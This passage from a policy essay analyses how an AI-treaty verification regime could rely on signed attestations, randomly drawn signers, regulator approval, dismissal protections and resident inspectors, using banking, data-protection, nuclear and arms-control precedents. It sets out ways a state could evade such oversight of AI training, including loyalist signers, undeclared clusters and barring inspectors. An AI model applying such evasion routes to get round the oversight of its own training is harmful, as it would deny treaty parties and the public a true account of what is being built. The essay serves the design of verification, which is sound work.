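British bank regulators do this through the Senior Managers Regime, which the UK introduced in 2016 after a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped blame for failures around the 2008 financial crisis by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, describes the system in its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and each firm keeps a map of who is responsible for what.

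An AI laboratory could keep a similar map showing which signer answers for which computing cluster. A cluster with no named signer, or a signer who couldn't explain last month's bookings, would give inspectors something specific to ask about. The commission warned that "responsibility that is too thinly diffused can be too readily disowned", and without a map five signers could each say that someone else was responsible for a run.

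The state's obvious response is to appoint a loyalist as head of computing, if it has one who can do the job. It could also use an undeclared cluster, and the treaty would then depend on whoever counts the chips to find it.

### Drawing names at random

The verification authority could choose the signers by lot. In the earlier example of a laboratory with 200 eligible employees, 60 of them willing to lie, five signers drawn at random would all be willing to lie about 0.2% of the time. If the state had vetted the staff so thoroughly that 190 were willing, as it might at a military laboratory, the probability would be about 77%.

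These figures assume that everybody in the laboratory knows about the run. Most employees probably wouldn't, and those who don't know would sign because they believe the statement. Suppose that only 30 of the 200 know, and that nine of those 30 would lie. Together with the 170 who don't know, that makes 179 people who would sign. The state would then get all five signatures 57% of the time, even though most of those who know would refuse.

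| Who is in the draw | How many would sign | Chance that all five sign |
|---|---|---|
| 200 employees who all know about the run | 60 | 0.2% |
| The same 200 after thorough vetting | 190 | 77% |
| 200 employees, of whom only 30 know | 179 | 57% |
| Only the 30 who know | 9 | 0.09% |
| Only the 30 who know, all loyalists | 30 | 100% |

Drawing from the whole staff therefore restores the selection condition but weakens the knowledge condition. The authority would do far better to draw from people likely to know, such as everyone whose account can start a job on a large cluster. With that pool, if the 30 insiders were ordinary employees, the state would get five false signatures only about once in 1,100 draws.

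A determined state would respond by letting only loyalists onto the project. But it would have to find 30 of them instead of five, and all 30 would have to be able to do the work. If officials judge each person's loyalty correctly 95% of the time, as in the earlier example, they have a 21% chance of being right about all 30 insiders, compared with 77% for five hand-picked signers. Each new draw may also select someone the officials misjudged, while five hand-picked signers who lie once will probably lie again.

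The draw works only if the list of names is complete. A ministry that supplied the list would leave out anyone it distrusted, so the authority would need to build its own from payrolls, building passes and computer accounts. It should also give little notice, because a state that learned the names a month ahead would have time to threaten the five people drawn. If each person answered privately to an inspector, the state might learn that one of the five had refused without learning which. It could punish all five, but that would be hard to hide.

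### Approval by a regulator

Under the Senior Managers Regime, a bank can't appoint someone to a senior post until a regulator approves. If an outside body had this power over signers, the state could still propose loyalists, but the outside body could reject them.

British regulators seldom formally reject applications. In the year to September 2020, the PRA received 1,360 applications and approved 1,146, while firms withdrew 98. It had never issued a formal rejection, and it interviewed only around 5% of candidates. Some firms probably withdrew to avoid a refusal, since they can do so before the regulator decides. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which shares responsibility for the regime, reports in *Theme 1* that withdrawals are also more common than formal refusals in its authorisation work generally, though withdrawals fell from 809 in 2023/24 to 389 in 2025/26.

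The evidence that the regime improves behaviour is positive but not very strong. In the PRA's survey, 94% of senior managers said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. But they were answering their own regulator, and the PRA itself advises caution about the result. In a separate survey by the Banking Standards Board, the share of bank employees who thought their leaders took responsibility when things went wrong rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019, though many other things could have caused that rise.

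Punishment under SMCR has been rare. GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR*, a trade article, describes a freedom of information request that turned up a single enforcement action. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 after he tried to identify a whistleblower.

A verification authority would also have to judge whether a candidate would lie for her country, which bank regulators don't test. Their "fit and proper" test covers competence, training and personal character, and a respected scientist who was willing to lie could pass it easily. Even if the authority somehow spotted nine out of ten of the 60 willing employees, six would get through, and the state needs five. If rival governments controlled the authority, they could also use the approval process to keep rejecting the other side's best researchers.

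Such powers tend to weaken when nothing seems to be wrong. In 2024–25 the two regulators approved nearly 6,400 applications, according to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2025), a consultation paper aimed at halving the regime's burden on firms. The government's response, HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), proposes letting firms do their own checks for some senior posts and simply notify the regulator of the appointment. Most respondents supported this, but a minority warned that firms might make unsuitable appointments under pressure from group headquarters, and that regulators would see less of the turnover in senior posts. Banks may well be able to tolerate those risks, but a verification authority would want the approval rule to remove them.

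### Protection from dismissal

A signer is freer to refuse if she can't lose her job over it. Article 38(3) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives this kind of protection to data protection officers, who check whether their own organisations follow the law on personal data. The organisation may not dismiss or penalise them for doing that job.

In *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered the case of a German company that had removed its data protection officer, who also chaired the works council representing its staff. He challenged the removal under German law, which allows such a dismissal only for just cause. As SCL's *CJEU rules on dismissal of a data protection officer under the GDPR* explains, the court accepted that national law may be stricter than the GDPR if it doesn't undermine the regulation. An employer must still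 be able to remove an officer whose conflict of interest prevents him from acting independently.

X-FAB acted at the request of the state data protection authority in Thuringia, according to Reed Smith's *CJEU rules on DPO conflicts of interest under the GDPR*. The authority may have been right about the conflict. But under an AI treaty, a regulator working for a violating state could make the same request about an honest signer and give the same respectable reason.

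The court also held that an officer may have a conflict if his other duties involve deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data. EU law therefore tries to separate the person who checks from the person who decides. A rule that the head of computing must sign gives both roles to one person, because he knows the facts. A treaty could reasonably require two signatures, one from a technical head who can't claim ignorance and one from a protected officer who has less to lose by refusing.

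Most data protection officers questioned in an investigation by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) said they could act independently, according to A&O Shearman's *European Data Protection Board adopts report on Data Protection Officers* (2024). Authorities from 25 countries or regions took part. The board's own report, *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), nevertheless lists conflicts of interest and lack of independence among seven areas of concern. IAPP's *EDPB coordinated enforcement sheds light on DPO compliance* adds that the pattern of participation may have skewed the findings. As far as the report's summaries show, none of these officers faced a government that wanted them to lie.

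### Notice of removals

A weaker rule would let an employer dismiss a signer only after giving notice and explaining why. US law has a similar rule for inspectors general, the officials who look for fraud and waste inside federal agencies. The president must give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons before removing one.

In January 2025 President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general with immediate effect, in an email that cited "changing priorities". Eight of them sued. CBS News' *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump* reports that Judge Ana Reyes found that he had plainly broken the law but declined to reinstate them, partly because he could give the required notice and dismiss them again after 30 days.

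So the rule didn't keep anyone in post, but it made the dismissals a clear and public breach. Under a similar rule, a verification authority would hear about every replacement and could interview the departing signer during the notice period, while she still had her pass and could read the logs. A government that skipped the notice would have broken a rule that foreigners can check without entering a laboratory. The simplest way for a government to avoid the rule would be to persuade her to resign, so the notice would have to cover resignations and transfers too.

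### Who controls the regulator

Approval and protection from dismissal both need an enforcer, which within a country is usually an agency or court of the same state. On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court strengthened the president's control over such agencies by ruling 6–3 that Congress may not restrict the president's power to remove members of "independent" executive agencies (Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026). The case arose after Trump dismissed a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The ruling overturned a 91-year-old precedent (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026).

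If Congress created an AI regulator to approve signers, the president could therefore probably dismiss its leaders at will. The ruling is about agency heads, so Congress could still make it illegal for a private laboratory to sack a signer, and the signer might be able to sue if it did. A Chinese signer would be much less likely to win such a case against a ministry.

The power to approve each signer and block any dismissal would be of little use in a state-directed violation unless the verification authority held it. The World Anti-Doping Agency could not block Yuri Ganus's dismissal from his post in Russia. Even if the authority had these powers, a state could keep a signer in her office and on salary but stop telling her anything.

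### Inspectors whom the state does not employ

A government can't promote or sack an inspector it doesn't employ. Scher proposes that the verification authority keep full-time auditors inside selected high-risk organisations. Article IX of the annotated draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also suggests auditors from the treaty's international agency, although it leaves penalties to an agency in each country.

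Scher's model is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978. Keeping them objective has been one of the main concerns from the start, according to a staff paper, NRC (1997). The inspectors usually live near the plant, where they could easily become friends with the people they inspect. According to NRC (2022), inspectors must disclose any existing relationship with plant staff or contractors and may not stay at one plant for more than seven years. The agency also discourages them from joining social activities with plant employees.

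These precautions protect an inspector from the plant's owner, but the US government still employs him. Breakthrough Journal's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* describes an executive order requiring the NRC and other agencies to send their regulatory decisions to the White House before completing them. In June 2025 the White House dismissed an NRC commissioner.

In March 2026 the commission voted for a leaner oversight system. That system and other changes, some still only proposed, reduce baseline inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The NRC attributes the reduction to safer plants, better technology, an act of Congress and another executive order. In *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group,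 objects to a decision to phase out security inspections in which the NRC stages mock terrorist attacks on plants.

The NRC may be right that safer plants need fewer inspections. But a government that wanted fewer visitors in its AI laboratories could cut its own inspectors' hours in much the same way and give an equally ordinary explanation.

#### Who inspected under past treaties

Arms control treaties have usually avoided this problem by sending foreign inspectors. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, checking what left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) uses the case to introduce data from the Alva Myrdal Centre's catalogue of inspection arrangements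 in arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. The centre is at Uppsala University in Sweden.

*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) sorts 99 of these arrangements by who inspects. In agreements between two countries, the parties inspect each other in 58 of 61 cases. In agreements with more members, the parties inspect each other in 53% of cases, a body created by the treaty inspects in 26%, and an existing outside body inspects in 21%. None of these categories consists of a state's own employees vouching for it. The data cover only what treaties provide for, so they can't show how often anyone used the arrangements or whether they caught cheating.

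For a treaty between the United States and China, the obvious precedent is Votkinsk, where the inspectors came from the rival state. A rival's inspectors have a strong incentive to inspect thoroughly, but they may also steal trade secrets or exaggerate what they find. An international body is easier to trust on both counts but harder to staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspectors who hope for a job at the laboratory they inspect are also not very independent.

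#### Inspection instead of attestation

Once an auditor can read a cluster's logs himself, the honesty of the head of research matters much less. The treaty then depends on the auditor's access, competence and employer rather than on her fear of prison. Inspection has largely replaced attestation, and it provides much of the protection people hoped to get from signatures.

A loyal signer's statement would still give the auditor something to check if it were specific. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, explains that the IAEA compares what states report with what its inspectors find and with other information, such as news reports and scientific papers. An auditor could make the same kind of comparison with a signed statement that a particular cluster trained no models in March, which would be much more useful than a statement that "we are complying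 with the treaty."

A determined state can keep auditors away from the training run by using a site they don't know about or by refusing them entry, as Iran is doing with nuclear inspectors. Apart from a visit to the Bushehr power plant in September, IAEA inspectors had not entered Iran's key nuclear sites between June 2025, when Israel and the United States attacked the sites, and mid-November 2026. An Iranian official said that inspectors would stay out until the war had ended and the United States had met Iran's conditions, according to Khaleej Times' *Iran says will not allow UN inspections of damaged nuclear sites* (2026). Bombed sites in wartime are a special case, but seventeen months would be long enough for five 13-week training runs.

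A state that shuts inspectors out at least alerts other governments, whereas one that submits five false signatures gives them no such warning. In Iran's case, the IAEA's board referred the country to the UN Security Council in September, and the agency reported in November that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

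Attestation and inspection could also work together. Chennery and colleagues found that international bodies run nine of the 13 arrangements for challenge inspections. But Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that governments have tended not to request such inspections when the suspected state has a powerful ally. They suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so no government has to make the accusation. A missing signature could also trigger one. An employee with a grudge might then cause an unnecessary inspection, but an honest signer could bring in inspectors just by declining to sign.

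### Signatures from ministers, commanders and party secretaries

Moving the work to a state-run laboratory, or giving orders through a party organisation, protects the people with real authority because they don't have to sign. A treaty could require the defence minister, the commander in charge of military computing and the party secretary of each state enterprise to each declare that they had ordered no prohibited work, had asked the bodies under them, and had found none. The treaty would also have to cover state bodies without exemption. Otherwise the commander could truthfully sign while overseeing a huge run, because the run would be exempt.

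This puts the penalty on the people who give the orders and makes ignorance a poor excuse. It does nothing for the selection condition, because a minister who has ordered a violation is himself the would-be violator and will sign. As with party secretaries, the state could also send the order through somebody who isn't on the list.

Ministers' signatures would probably be most useful when a company has tacit state approval. An official who suspects a laboratory but prefers not to check would have to certify that he had checked, knowing that the next government will inherit his files.

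### "Even if directed by a superior"

Scher suggests that world leaders publicly declare covert AI development a serious offence "even if directed by a superior", and that they repeat the message at every level of command. An engineer under pressure from a ministry could then refuse a little more easily by quoting her own president, at least if the official pressuring her was acting without the president's support.

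Scher's precedent is a 1973 directive in which CIA director James Schlesinger ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. He had just learned that the agency had helped E. Howard Hunt, one of the organisers of the Watergate burglary. The replies filled nearly 700 pages, later known as the "family jewels", and described opened mail, surveillance of Americans and plots to kill foreign leaders. People in a very secretive organisation will evidently reveal a good deal if their director tells them to. But Schlesinger was new to the job and was asking mostly about what had happened under his predecessors, so he had little to lose from honest answers.

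A leader who has secretly ordered a violation can make the same public declaration and not mean it. Scher accepts that a declaration isn't verification in the usual sense, but notes that rivals could see it. For a dishonest leader, the declaration would mainly make recruitment more awkward. Whoever brings the order to 20 engineers has to explain why the president's public words don't apply to them. Most of the engineers would probably accept that national security required an exception, but one or two might not.

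### When a company cheats alone

Nearly all of these rules work better when the government wants to comply with the treaty. An honest regulator can then reject a chief executive's friend as a signer, a court can protect a signer who refuses, and a minister has no reason to lie. Khanna and colleagues found that fraud was more common where chief executives had appointed more of the people around them, which suggests that outside approval of signers could help.

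Attestations and resident auditors would both cost little. If 50 laboratories each needed five signatures four times a year, and each signature took five hours (the SEC's 2002 estimate for certifying a foreign company's annual report), signing would take 5,000 hours a year, or about three people working full time. Three resident auditors at each laboratory would add up to 150 people. Their salaries would total about $20 million a year at the top of the current range for international inspectors, or $75 million if the authority paid each of them $500,000. Attestation might stop a company from cheating, and stopping even one would easily justify three people's time.

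Signing can also turn into a ritual. About 139,000 people in British finance below senior manager level hold certificates of fitness that their employers must renew every year, and several respondents told HM Treasury that the certificate had become a formality. A treaty would do better to have a few signers make specific statements than to have thousands sign a general one.

The more serious problem would arise if governments trusted the signatures too much. A finance ministry looking for savings could point to several years of complete attestations and ask why the authority still needs 150 auditors. If the authority cut even a few auditors for that reason, the attestations would have made a state-directed violation easier.
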